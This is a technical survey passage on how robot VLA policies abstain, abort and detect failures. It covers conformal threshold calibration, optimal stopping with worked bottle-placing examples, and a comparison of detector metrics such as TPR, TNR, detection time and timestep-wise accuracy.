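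Izzo and colleagues tested the router on 720 simulated episodes with SmolVLA, a compact VLA policy. Most episodes involved altered objects, positions, instructions or surroundings. Without the router, the policy failed in 452 episodes, or 63%. With it, the robot acted in 309 episodes and succeeded in 291, so coverage was 43% and selective risk was about 6%. The router also led to 23 more successes. Abstaining alone can't add successes, so the added scene descriptions probably helped too. Across SmolVLA and a second policy, π0, 641 of the 682 abstentions came in episodes that would otherwise have failed.

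The results on a real arm were similar but come from only 90 episodes. The robot acted in 50 of them and succeeded in 48. Six of its 40 abstentions were unnecessary.

The router decides before the robot moves, so none of its abstentions is an abort. But it can't respond to anything that happens later, such as a person moving the bottle. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) updates its prediction at each step, estimating the probability that the whole episode will succeed given everything the robot has observed so far. The unit of prediction is still the episode, because each estimate is checked against the success or failure of the whole attempt.

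The method estimates the probability of success from how familiar each moment is. Huang and colleagues assign a random string of +1s and −1s to each step of the successful demonstrations and train a small network to predict the string from the policy's internal representation and the step number. If a situation occurs only once, the network can learn its string exactly. If it occurs 100 times, with 100 different strings, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. The expected squared size of the prediction is proportional to 1/n for a situation that occurs n times, so a large output indicates an unfamiliar situation. Huang and colleagues convert the average or the highest output so far into a probability of success using a formula with two adjustable parameters, which they fit to episodes with known outcomes, including failures.

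With the π0.5 policy on three sets of simulated tasks, the method gave failed episodes a higher risk than successful ones in 87.6% of pairs. A constant forecast equal to the policy's average success rate scores 50% on this measure because it gives every episode the same risk. But the constant forecast had a lower calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual success rates), at 0.017 compared with 0.062 for the method. The policy succeeded about 91% of the time, so forecasting 91% for every episode is nearly right on average but doesn't help decide which episodes to stop.

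Waiting for more evidence usually helped. The mean squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.082 before the robot moved to 0.067 halfway through the episode. However, Huang and colleagues located the halfway point with hindsight, because it depends on when the robot first succeeded in a successful episode. If failed episodes run to the time limit, their halfway points come later, and the highest output over more steps tends to be larger. This may make failures look easier to detect than they would be in live use.

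They also tested whether the estimates could show when a robot needs help. They ranked 300 completed episodes by the highest risk each had reached, then reran the riskiest 10% with an expert policy that took over for up to four chunks before handing control back. The overall success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Helping in 30% of episodes raised it only to 92.0%.

The robot worked without help in 90% of episodes. The share of chunks completed without help would be higher, because the expert supplied only a few chunks in each assisted episode. Huang and colleagues recognize that a live monitor couldn't reproduce this selection, because partway through an episode there is no way to tell how high the risk will eventually rise. A live monitor needs a threshold chosen beforehand.

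### How small error rates compound

Some systems abstain at a finer level than the whole episode. Singh and colleagues' layer withholds individual action chunks, and a monitor can also check every step. A small error rate per chunk or step can mean a large error rate per episode.

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of the steps in sound episodes, meaning those that would succeed if left alone. If the errors are independent, the probability that a 200-step episode passes without an alarm is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.13. The monitor therefore stops about 87% of sound episodes. In general, with a false alarm rate a per check and n checks,

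share of sound episodes stopped = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

Coverage of 99% per step can thus mean coverage of only 13% per episode. To stop no more than 5% of sound episodes, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm in 3,900 steps. If it checked once per eight-step chunk, it would make only 25 checks per episode, and a 1% false-alarm rate would stop 22% of sound episodes.

The number of checks also varies between episodes. In simulated tests in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), SmolVLA executed 25 steps before computing its next chunk, and episodes lasted 140 to 520 steps. If false alarms were independent across chunks, a 1% false alarm rate per chunk would stop 6% of the shortest sound episodes and 19% of the longest.

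The risk of harm also compounds over an episode. If each executed chunk has an independent 3% chance of causing a violation, a 25-chunk episode has a 53% chance of containing at least one. A selective risk that seems acceptable per chunk may therefore be unacceptable to the user over a whole episode.

In practice, though, errors at nearby steps are correlated. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so a monitor that gives a high score at one step usually gives a high score at the next. Some causes of false alarms, such as an unusual tablecloth, also last for the whole episode. Alarms therefore cluster in a few episodes. If the 200 steps behaved like ten independent blocks of 20, with every step in a block giving the same result, a 1% false alarm rate per step would stop about 10% of sound episodes. If all 200 steps always gave the same result, it would stop 1%. The same rate per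 step could stop anywhere from 1% to 87% of sound episodes, or even more if alarms rarely fall in the same episode, so the false alarm rate per episode has to be measured on whole episodes.

### Setting the threshold from each episode's highest score

Calibrating the threshold on whole episodes controls the rate per episode without modelling these correlations. The monitor runs on a set of successful calibration episodes without stopping them and records the highest score in each. A monitor with a fixed threshold stops an episode exactly when the episode's highest score exceeds the threshold, so the threshold only has to be high enough that few successful episodes exceed it.

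*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful calibration episodes per task and sets the threshold at the largest of their 19 maxima. If a new successful episode comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ranking highest and causing a false alarm. The general method, conformal prediction, sorts the n calibration maxima from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted false alarm rate per episode.

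The "+ 1" accounts for the new episode and matters when n is small. With 20 calibration episodes and a permitted rate of 10%, the formula selects the 19th-lowest maximum, which gives a false alarm rate of 2 in 21, or 9.5%. Taking 90% of 20 instead selects the 18th, which gives 3 in 21, or 14%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction, so it describes its error rate as approximate.

As *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out, this argument requires only that episodes be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Steps within an episode need not be independent.

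A single threshold can make a monitor insensitive for much of the episode. Suppose the score normally reaches 8 when the gripper closes on the bottle but stays near 2 while the arm carries it. A threshold of 8 would miss a score of 5 during the carry, although that score is far from normal at that point. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the single threshold simple but conservative, and also gives a version that varies over time. *Foresight* (2026) sets out the calculation for a varying threshold. For each calibration episode, it finds the largest deviation from the usual score at the same step:

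R = the maximum over t of (s(t) − μ(t))/σ(t).

Here s(t) is the score at step t, μ(t) is the average score at that step in successful episodes, and σ(t) measures how much the score normally varies. The alarm sounds when s(t) reaches μ(t) + qσ(t), where q is the chosen quantile of these R values. Each calibration episode still contributes one number, so this method also controls the false alarm rate per episode.

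Neither version limits the share of failures that the monitor misses, because the calibration set contains only successes. The limit on false alarms can also fail to hold when conditions change. Römer and colleagues calibrated several monitors at the 90% quantile of the episode maxima, which should stop roughly 10% of successful episodes. Most of their test episodes had altered scenes. Their own monitor stopped 19% of successful test episodes, and two monitors that detect unfamiliar observations stopped 42% and 46%. The small calibration sets, of 10 or 20 episodes per task, may explain part of the excess, but the altered scenes more likely caused the largest errors.

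### Why steps are not separate test cases

Because a robot's actions determine what it sees next, a single mistake can affect every later step. If the gripper closes beside the bottle at step 60, each later image may show an empty gripper, and a monitor might raise an alarm at all 140 remaining steps. Counting by step gives 140 correct alarms, but the monitor has detected only one mistake.

This dependence makes a test look larger than it is. Römer and colleagues recorded 152 episodes on a real robot, each lasting 160 to 500 steps, with a new chunk every 15 steps. That gives roughly 1,700 to 5,200 decisions, but from only 152 episodes. If each episode contains 20 decisions that all turn out the same way, treating them as independent makes the margin of error about 4.5 times too narrow.

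Counting by step also gives long episodes more weight. Suppose 90 of 100 episodes succeed after 150 steps each, and 10 fail at a time limit of 300 steps. The failure rate is 10% by episode, but 18% of the steps belong to failed episodes. A policy that fails quickly, say by dropping the bottle at once, would have a lower failure rate by step than one that fails just as often but slowly and harmlessly.

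Counting each episode as one prediction also lets researchers draw a risk-coverage curve from recordings. They can let every episode run to its end while the monitor only records its scores. For any threshold, they can then work out which episodes the monitor would have stopped. It would not have intervened in the rest, so the recorded outcomes of those episodes give the selective risk. The recordings don't show what would have happened after the monitor stopped an episode.

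A single recording can't be used to evaluate every threshold if the layer withholds a chunk and lets the policy try another. After the first withheld chunk, the robot is in a state that the recording never reached, so the rest of the recording doesn't show what the robot would do next. The robot has to be run separately for each threshold.

### Which unit to use

Coverage by instruction is suited to testing whether a system recognizes tasks it should decline, provided the test includes both sound and unsound instructions. Coverage by chunk suits a layer that filters chunks, because it shows how often the layer interferes. Reports should also give the share of episodes that contain at least one violation, which can't be calculated from the rate per chunk. Coverage by step is mainly useful for measuring exposure, such as how much of its working time a robot spends without human help.

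The episode is the best default unit for comparing ways of abstaining. Each episode has a definite outcome, different episodes can be close to independent, and users can understand a false alarm rate per episode. Counting by episode also allows comparisons between systems that decide at different times. Izzo and colleagues compared their router, which decides before the robot moves, with SAFE, a detector that monitors the policy's internal features during the episode. On altered tasks, they averaged the share of failures each system caught and the share of successes it let through. The router scored 93.6% and SAFE 89.5%.

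The comparison covers which episodes each system stopped, but not when. SAFE can raise its alarm after the arm has begun to move, and that alarm scores the same as a refusal at the start. Reports of coverage by episode should therefore count refusals before motion separately from aborts, and include the detection time, which is the moment of the first alarm.

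## When should a robot stop partway through a task?

Chow's rule compares answering with rejecting. In the middle of an episode, a robot can also take one more step and then decide again. Choosing when to stop is therefore an optimal stopping problem.

Suppose a classifier has a 30% chance of mislabeling a machine part from a photograph, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection. Under Chow's rule, the classifier rejects the part. But suppose it could take a second photograph, which adds a loss of 0.05 and has a 50% chance of revealing the correct label. If the second photograph doesn't help, the classifier can still reject the part, so the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.15. This is lower than the expected loss of 0.3 for labeling the part now or 0.2 for rejecting it now.

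The standard way to solve such problems is backward induction. At the last step, waiting is impossible, so Chow's rule applies. One step earlier, the value of continuing is the average value of the best choices at the last step. Repeating this calculation back to the start gives the best choice at every point. *CC-AOS* (2026) applies backward induction to problems with a limited number of observations. It also shows that as the penalty for each observation rises, the lowest achievable total loss rises more and more slowly, because the best rule makes fewer observations.

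### A fixed reward for giving up

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and may abandon the attempt at any token, which ends the text. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and a fixed value r for abandoning the attempt. This value represents the worth of a fallback, such as passing the question to a person, and equals 1 − c in Chow's terms.

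If the model abandons a share α of the questions and answers a share S of the rest correctly, its expected reward is

J = αr + (1 − α)S.

The coverage is 1 − α, and S is one minus the selective risk. Suppose r is 0.5, and the model abandons 40 of 100 questions and answers 48 of the other 60 correctly. Then J is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.68.

The formula describes a whole set of questions, but the model has to decide at each token. An optimal rule would compare r with the value of continuing, including the chance to give up later. That value depends on the rule itself, so the definition is circular. Davidov and colleagues avoid this by using the value of the original model, which never gives up. With rewards of 0 and 1, this value, V, is the probability that the finished answer will be correct. Their rule is to abandon the text as soon as

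V < r.

This rule provably never does worse than always finishing, provided V is known exactly. The proof uses backward induction. At the last token, the rule either takes r because r exceeds V, or finishes as the original model would. At any earlier token, it either takes r for the same reason or continues to later tokens, where it has already been shown to do at least as well as the original model. It does strictly better if the model can ever reach a point where V is below r.

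### When waiting pays

The comparison with a rule that decides only once, at a fixed token, is less clear-cut. The threshold rule can give up on a text that would have recovered before the fixed token. Davidov and colleagues call the resulting loss the recovery surplus:

recovery surplus = the average of max(V − r, 0) at the fixed token, counting texts that the threshold rule had already abandoned and zero for all others.

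The threshold rule's expected reward is provably at least that of the fixed rule minus this surplus, so the threshold rule is at least as good when the surplus is zero. This happens if the fixed rule decides before the first token, because the threshold rule can't have given up any earlier, or if texts with a low value never recover before the fixed token.

Suppose r is 0.6 and a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, but its first line of working will show whether it has the right approach. Under the threshold rule, the model gives up immediately and earns 0.6. If it decides after the first line instead, it earns 1 in half of cases and 0.6 in the other half, for an average of 0.8. The difference of 0.2 equals the recovery surplus, 0.5 × (1 − 0.6).

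This example also seems to contradict a claim in the paper's appendix that the threshold rule satisfies a condition every optimal rule must meet. The condition permits giving up only if continuing is worth less than r, but here continuing for one line is worth 0.8. The appendix sets the value after the next token to zero whenever the rule gives up, which leaves out the reward the model could have received by continuing.

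Waiting can never reduce the expected reward in this setting as long as the model can still give up afterwards, because the reward for giving up stays the same and J leaves out the computation used to generate tokens. The benefit of stopping early is that it saves this computation.

Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal if the original model is optimal. The proof relies on the model choosing every token, which lets an optimal model follow the best available text with certainty, so its value never changes during generation. A robot can't choose whether a bottle slips, so the value of even a perfect policy can rise and fall during an episode.

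The threshold rule worked well on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. A small network estimated V at each token from the model's internal activations. Phi-3, a small language model, answered 16% of the problems correctly without abstaining. When it abandoned 90% of them, it answered 64% of the rest correctly, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at the start or at token 100. A version of Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics answered 43% correctly without abstaining. When it abandoned 90% of the problems, it answered 91% of the rest correctly, compared with 75% for the best of those methods. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of token 100 was arbitrary. They also did not compare the rule with methods that judge the completed answer, which should do well when the number of tokens generated doesn't matter.

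### A stopping cost that depends on the state

A fixed r doesn't suit the bottle task, where stopping is worse at some points in the episode than at others. Davidov and colleagues suggest a state-dependent reward as future work. The extension below is this report's own derivation.

Let g(s) be the value of stopping in state s, including the effects of the fallback. Let W(s) be the highest expected value the robot can achieve from that state. Then

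W(s) = max{g(s), the average of W(s′) over the possible next states s′}.

The robot should stop when g(s) is larger than the average. If g(s) is the same everywhere and only one decision remains, this is Chow's rule.

Suppose placing the bottle successfully is worth +1, a hazard such as a broken bottle is worth −4, and the probability of a hazard is 0.25. Declining before the robot moves is worth 0. If the robot can't abort, attempting the task is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4), or −0.25, so the robot should decline.

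Now suppose a perfect warning arrives while the robot is carrying the bottle. It sounds in every episode that would end in a hazard and in no others, and it leaves time to abort at a cost of k. Starting is then worth

0.75 − 0.25k.

With an abort cost of 1, this is 0.5, so the robot should start. The break-even cost is 3.

| Plan | Coverage by episode | Selective risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
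| Always decline | 0% | Undefined | 0 |
| Always finish | 100% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Start, abort on warning at a cost of 1 | 75% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Start, abort on warning at a cost of 3 | 75% | 0% | 0 |
| Start, abort on warning at a cost of 3.5 | 75% | 0% | −0.125 |

Coverage and selective risk are the same in the last three rows, although starting is worthwhile in only one of them. If an abort costs 3.5, the robot should still abort when the warning sounds, because a hazard would cost 4, but it should not have started the task. So a correct decision to abort doesn't justify the attempt.

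A threshold on the unaided policy's value gives the wrong decision in the original case because it ignores the robot's ability to abort later. The unaided policy is worth −0.25 at the start and declining is worth 0, so the robot declines and forgoes an expected gain of 0.5. Assuming that aborting never carries a penalty leads to the opposite mistake, because starting then appears to be worth 0.75 whatever the actual penalty is.

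The hazard probability that justifies stopping also changes during the episode. If the robot will receive no further warnings and the probability of a hazard is q, finishing has an expected value of 1 − 5q. The robot should decline before moving if q is above 20%. Once it is moving, it should abort only if q is above 40% when aborting has a value of −1, and only if q is above 80% when aborting has a value of −3. A single confidence threshold for the whole episode would be too cautious at some moments or too permissive at others.

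Real warnings are imperfect. If the warning sounds in 80% of hazardous episodes and 10% of safe ones, starting the task is worth only 0.2 when the abort cost is 1. The break-even abort cost drops from 3 with a perfect warning to about 1.7.

An imperfect warning is more useful if it comes early. Suppose it sounds while the robot is still reaching, when an abort costs 0.2, and the perfect warning follows during the carry, when an abort costs 1. Backward induction gives the best plan:

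- If the early warning sounds, the probability of a hazard is 72.7%. Carrying on until the perfect warning is worth 0.273 − 0.727, or about −0.45. Stopping immediately is worth −0.2, so the robot should stop.
- If the early warning doesn't sound, the probability of a hazard is 6.9%. Carrying on is worth 0.931 − 0.069, or about 0.86, so the robot should continue.
- The early warning sounds in 27.5% of episodes. Starting is therefore worth 0.275 × (−0.2) + 0.725 × 0.862, or 0.57, compared with 0.5 with the perfect warning alone.

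In these examples, the robot has to start the task to learn whether it is safe. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of an animal or robot choosing between two rewards, one of uncertain value. If observations improve as it gets closer, approaching the uncertain reward just to learn about it can be the best choice, even if that reward currently looks somewhat worse. For a hazardous task, this argument supports starting only while the robot can still stop with little loss.

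### When stopping takes time

The discussion so far has assumed a known penalty for aborting, but in practice the fallback may take time and may fail. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) studies this problem for machines such as drones. In its model, the machine is healthy, defective or failed, and noisy signals give only indirect evidence of a defect. If the operator aborts, the machine needs time to return to safety and can fail on the way.

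Let M be the cost of an unfinished mission and F the additional cost of losing the machine. The expected costs are

abort: M + F × (probability of failure during the return)

continue: (M + F) × (probability of failure before the next signal) + the expected cost from then on.

The best rule for aborting can depend on the stage of the mission as well as the probability of a defect. Sun and colleagues assume that the return never gets shorter as the mission proceeds and that a defective machine never becomes less likely to fail over time. In the simplest version of their model, early in the mission, the operator should abort if the probability of a defect is high enough. After some point near the end, aborting may never be worthwhile, because finishing is nearly as quick as returning.

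Between these stages, aborting may be best only when the probability of a defect lies within a certain range. Above that range, the machine will probably fail on the way back anyway. Suppose M is 1, F is 4, and a machine known to be defective has a 98% chance of failing whether it finishes or returns. The expected loss is 1 + 0.98 × 4, or 4.92, for aborting and 0.98 × 5, or 4.90, for finishing, so finishing is better even though the defect is certain. If the return takes no time, the range has no upper limit, and aborting is best whenever the probability of a defect is above a single threshold.

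A robot could face a similar choice if its grip on the bottle begins to slip just above a sturdy rack. Finishing the placement may be safer than carrying the bottle back across the table. This reasoning doesn't apply to a cracked shelf, where finishing the placement is itself the hazard. Being close to the end is then no reason to continue, unlike in the drone model, where finishing the mission is a success and the harm comes from a breakdown.

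### Estimating the value of continuing

The simplest way to estimate V is to label every moment of a completed episode with the episode's final outcome and train a network to predict that label, as Davidov and colleagues did for text. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the probability of success. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a separate model in a similar way, on a robot policy's own attempts and their outcomes. It reports more accurate estimates than the value network in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, even though both estimate the same quantity in the setting it tested.

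In a hazardous task, the probability of success is not enough to decide whether to stop, because some failures are worse than others. With the values above, and a harmless failure counted as 0, a state with a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of harmless failure is worth 0.6. If the other 40% are hazards, the state is worth −1. If aborting is worth −0.5, the robot should continue in the first state and stop in the second. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) defines value as the probability of reaching the goal before reaching a failure state. This value can distinguish the two states if only hazards count as failure states, but a designer still has to weigh hazards against success.

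Some measures that robotics researchers call values also mix the chance of success with speed. The value function in π*0.6 (2025), a VLA policy that learns from its own experience, predicts the number of steps left until success as a negative number. Failure gets a large negative value, and the results are rescaled to between −1 and 0. If failure is close to −1, a value of −0.5 could mean certain success after half of the maximum episode length, which is no reason to stop, or an even chance of immediate success or failure, which would be a reason to consider stopping.

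The same ambiguity affects a test of whether VLA policies already contain information about success. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear predictors on the internal features of several policies, using 1,400 simulated attempts. The target is 0 at every step of a failed attempt. In a successful attempt, it is 1 at the last step and falls by 1% for each step before that, so it is only 0.37 when success is certain but 100 steps away. They call this signal "value-like" because it isn't a true value function.

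The predictor for π0.5 correctly ordered about 92% of pairs of moments from the same task and step, so it wasn't relying only on elapsed time. It explained 74% of the variation in the target on familiar tasks but only 55% on unseen ones. A baseline built on random projections explained 56% on familiar tasks and 39% on unseen ones, so much of the fit may not depend on what the policy has learned. The results suggest that a monitor could produce a useful ranking with little computation, but the ranking would still need calibration before it could be weighed against the harm from aborting.

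Estimating g(s) requires data from aborts, which recordings of uninterrupted episodes don't contain. In a simulator, researchers can save a state, run the fallback from it, then restore the state and let the policy continue. Zhang, Nie and colleagues used this method to compare possible next actions. On a real robot, someone has to recreate each state by hand, and testing a fallback may break the bottle.

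A robot can also directly learn the difference in value between acting and waiting. In *Anticipatory Robot Goalkeeping via Monotone Optimal Stopping* (2026), a robot goalkeeper waits until the estimated value of starting a save is at least as high as the value of waiting. The researchers estimate the value of acting from attempts in which the robot made a save, and they constrain the estimated advantage of acting so that it never falls as the situation becomes more urgent. A monitor could learn when to abort in a similar way, but its training data would have to include real or simulated aborts.

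### What estimation errors do

When a designer sets a fixed threshold to abandon a desired share of cases, the estimates of V, the value of continuing, only have to be in the right order, like a classifier's confidence scores. But when the value of stopping depends on the state, the estimates of continuing and stopping both have to be accurate and on the same scale. For example, if continuing is worth 0.6 and stopping is worth 0.5, the robot should continue. Squaring every estimate of V preserves their order, but it lowers 0.6 to 0.36, so the robot stops.

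Random errors also matter, because one low estimate can end an episode that was going well. Davidov and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to their estimates, scaled to the spread of the texts' lowest estimates. On easy school mathematics, noise equal to that spread lowered selective accuracy by about 1% to 2%, and twice as much noise lowered it by about 7% to 9%. Noise lowered accuracy more on the competition problems. In these tests, they adjusted the threshold to keep the share of abandoned texts fixed, which a robot with a given abort cost can't do.

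Backward induction can introduce the opposite error. Suppose continuing and stopping are both worth 0, but the estimate for continuing is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Choosing the larger value gives 0.2 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.1. Backward induction carries this excess into the estimates for earlier steps, so starting a task can look better than it is. A wrong model of how failures develop also causes errors. In the drone study, a simplified model of the time between a defect and a failure raised costs by nearly 20%.

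In the bottle example, being able to abort makes the decision to start less sensitive to the estimated probability of a hazard. Without a warning, starting is worthwhile only if that probability is below 20%. With a perfect warning and a penalty of 1 for aborting, the threshold rises to 50%. But the decision now depends on how good the warning is. If the probability of a hazard is 25% and there are no false alarms, the warning has to catch more than a third of the hazards for starting to be better than declining.

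## How do robot failure detectors score the timing of an alarm?

The warning in the bottle example was useful because it came while the robot could still abort. A runtime failure detector is designed to give such warnings for a real policy. At each decision, it computes a score from the policy's observations, internal activations or planned actions, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. To test a detector, researchers run the policy for many episodes and compare the first alarm in each with the outcome. They have to score both which episodes set off an alarm and how early it came.

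### Alarms in the right episodes

Researchers usually treat a failed episode as a "positive". The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed episodes in which the detector raises an alarm. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful episodes in which it raises no alarm, so the false alarm rate is one minus the TNR. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the TNR.

If every alarm stops the robot, these rates determine coverage and selective risk by episode. For a policy that fails in a share f of episodes,

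coverage = (1 − f) × TNR + f × (1 − TPR)

selective risk = f × (1 − TPR)/coverage.

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8. If the policy fails half the time, coverage is 45% and selective risk is 11%. If it fails 10% of the time, coverage is 73% and selective risk is 1.4%.

None of these numbers depends on when the alarm sounds. Suppose every successful episode finishes within 250 steps and every failed one runs to the 300-step limit. A timer that sounds at step 251 has a TPR and a TNR of 1, although its only information is that the robot is still running. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* similarly notes that a detector that waits until the last step will probably be accurate but can't predict a failure before it happens.

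### SAFE: a score learned from failures

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted the internal activations of a VLA policy during ten simulated tasks. Activations from failing attempts gathered in the same region whatever the task, which suggested that a detector trained on some tasks might work on others.

At each decision, SAFE takes the activations from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into motor commands. A network of one or two layers turns them into a failure score. In one version, the network gives each decision a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total. The other version uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one decision to the next, and its score stays between 0 and 1. SAFE sets the alarm threshold from successful attempts at the training tasks, and the threshold varies over the episode.

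The network learns from both successful and failed episodes, with each moment labeled with the episode's final outcome, as in Davidov and colleagues' work on text. Nobody has to mark when a failure began, but the labels therefore contain no information about that timing.

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in four simulated settings and on a real arm, each time keeping some tasks out of the training data. To avoid depending on one threshold, they took the highest score in each episode and measured how often a failed episode's score exceeded a successful episode's. On the held-out simulated tasks, the running-total version of SAFE ordered 78.0% of these pairs correctly and the recurrent version 77.0%. The best alternative, which measures how close the current activations are to stored ones from past successes and failures, reached 73.9%. Other methods scored higher than SAFE on the held-out tasks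 in two of the four settings.

Episode length may account for part of these results. A running total can only grow, so an episode that runs to the time limit tends to reach a higher maximum than a quick success. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tested running totals of other scores and concluded that they detect failures mainly because failed episodes last longer. Length probably doesn't fully explain SAFE's results, because its recurrent version did about as well without a running total, although a recurrent network could also learn to track elapsed time.

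To judge the timing, Gu and colleagues marked by hand the moment in each failed episode when the robot seemed to have failed or to need help. They compared these moments with SAFE's average alarm time and concluded that SAFE can detect failures early, potentially before they happen. But an average can hide late alarms. If one failure occurs at 0.2 of the maximum episode length and another at 0.8, and both alarms sound at 0.4, the average alarm time is earlier than the average failure time of 0.5, even though the first alarm was late. In one of their real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen, and in another it came after an object had slipped out of the gripper. A late alarm may matter little if the robot has merely frozen, but it can't prevent the damage if the robot has dropped something fragile, such as a wine bottle.

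### FIPER: two signs at once

FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, learns only from successful episodes, because collecting failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings. It raises an alarm only when its scores for scene unfamiliarity and action uncertainty are above their thresholds at the same time. It requires both because the policy may still succeed in an unfamiliar scene, and uncertain actions also occur in successful episodes.

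The score for unfamiliar scenes is the gap between the outputs of two networks. One has random, fixed weights, and the other is trained to reproduce its output on observations from successful episodes. The gap is usually larger on unfamiliar observations because the second network was not trained on them. Both networks take as input the policy's encoding of the camera images, which leaves out much of the irrelevant visual detail.

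For the action score, the policy generates 30 to 256 possible action chunks from the same observation, depending on the task. FIPER divides the space around the robot into cells, counts how many of the sampled positions fall into each, and computes the entropy, which measures how spread out they are across the cells. Suppose 32 samples split evenly between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right. Their variance is large, but they fill only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples were spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy would be 4 bits. Entropy therefore distinguishes a policy with two good options from one with no clear plan. FIPER sums the entropy over all future steps in the chunk.

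Both scores are then summed over a window of recent decisions, so one odd image is less likely to set off the alarm. The main results use windows of 25 and 50 decisions. Episodes in one test task last at most 22 decisions, so the sums for that task are in effect also running totals. A threshold that rises during the episode can offset their growth.

The tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two tasks on real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). The researchers changed the sizes, shapes or starting positions of objects to provoke failures. Averaged over the five tasks, FIPER had a TPR of 0.92 and a TNR of 0.65. With the same type of threshold, an alarm on either sign alone would have caught every failure but stopped 95% of the successful episodes.

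The false alarm rate of 35% of successful episodes is still high, partly because the main results use a threshold set separately for each moment, which limits false alarms less strictly than one calibrated on whole episodes. Calibrating on whole episodes cut the false alarm rate to 16%, but it also lowered the TPR to 0.72 and delayed the average alarm from 0.30 to 0.47 of the maximum episode length. The researchers chose the more sensitive threshold because it scored higher on a new measure that combines accuracy with timing.

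### Detection time and timestep-wise accuracy

Detection time is the step of the first alarm divided by the maximum episode length. An alarm at step 90 of a possible 300 has a detection time of 0.3. To report one number for a whole test, researchers average over failed episodes, but they disagree about the failures that the detector missed. The figures for FIPER leave them out, while Gu and colleagues count each miss as a detection time of 1. The two averages are related by

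average with misses = TPR × (average without misses) + (1 − TPR).

Counting missed failures in the average detection time can change a comparison considerably. Without misses, the average is 0.30 for FIPER and 0.35 for logpZO, a detector that estimates how likely an observation would be in a successful episode. But logpZO caught only 55% of failures, so when each miss counts as a detection time of 1, its average rises to about 0.64, while FIPER's rises to about 0.36.

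*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* proposes timestep-wise accuracy (TWA) to reward detectors that are both accurate and early. Each failed episode earns one minus its detection time if the detector caught it and zero if the detector missed it. Then

TWA = ½ × (TNR + the average earned over all failed episodes).

The name comes from counting the steps at which the detector's output is correct. If the alarm sounds 30% of the way through a failed episode, the output is "failure" for the remaining 70%, so the episode scores 0.7. The average score over failed episodes therefore equals one minus the average detection time, measured as a fraction of the episode, with misses counted as 1.

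A detector that never raises an alarm has a TWA of 0.5, and so does one that raises an alarm at the first step of every episode. In the chair-pushing test, a detector based on clusters of familiar observations raised an alarm at the first step in all 20 episodes. The timer described earlier, which raises an alarm at step 251 of 300, has perfect balanced accuracy but a TWA of only 0.58.

TWA can also rank detectors wrongly for a hazardous task. Suppose detectors A and B monitor the same ten successful and ten failed episodes. Each raises one false alarm, so both have a TNR of 0.9. A detects all ten failures, each at time 0.6, while B detects five, each at time 0.1.

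| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Detection time, without misses | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Detection time, misses counted as 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| TWA | 0.65 | 0.675 |
| Selective risk, if every alarm stops the robot | 0% | 36% |
| Failures with an alarm before time 0.7 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

A's failed episodes score 0.4 each, so its TWA is ½ × (0.9 + 0.4), or 0.65. Half of B's failed episodes score 0.9 and the rest score 0, so its TWA is higher, at ½ × (0.9 + 0.45), or 0.675. But if the hazard in each failed episode becomes irreversible at time 0.7, A raised the alarm in time in all ten, while B did so in only five.

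If the hazard became irreversible at 0.5 instead, A would be too late every time and B would be the better detector. TWA would not change, because it falls steadily as the alarm is delayed, while the harm depends on whether the alarm comes before the commit point. An alarm at 0.69 scores 0.31 and one at 0.1 scores 0.9, even if both would have saved the bottle.

TWA's equal weighting of successes and failures is also a choice. The T-pushing test compared FIPER with STAC, a detector that measures how much the policy's successive plans for the same future moments disagree. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) includes STAC in a monitoring system that it describes as needing no failure data. STAC caught 49% of failures at an average time of 0.52, while FIPER caught 98% at 0.32. STAC still had the higher TWA, 0.58 against 0.55, because it raised false alarms in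 only 7% of successful episodes, compared with 56% for FIPER. The better detector depends on the job. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* notes that extra false alarms may be justified for a surgical robot, whereas in a warehouse a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every alarm.

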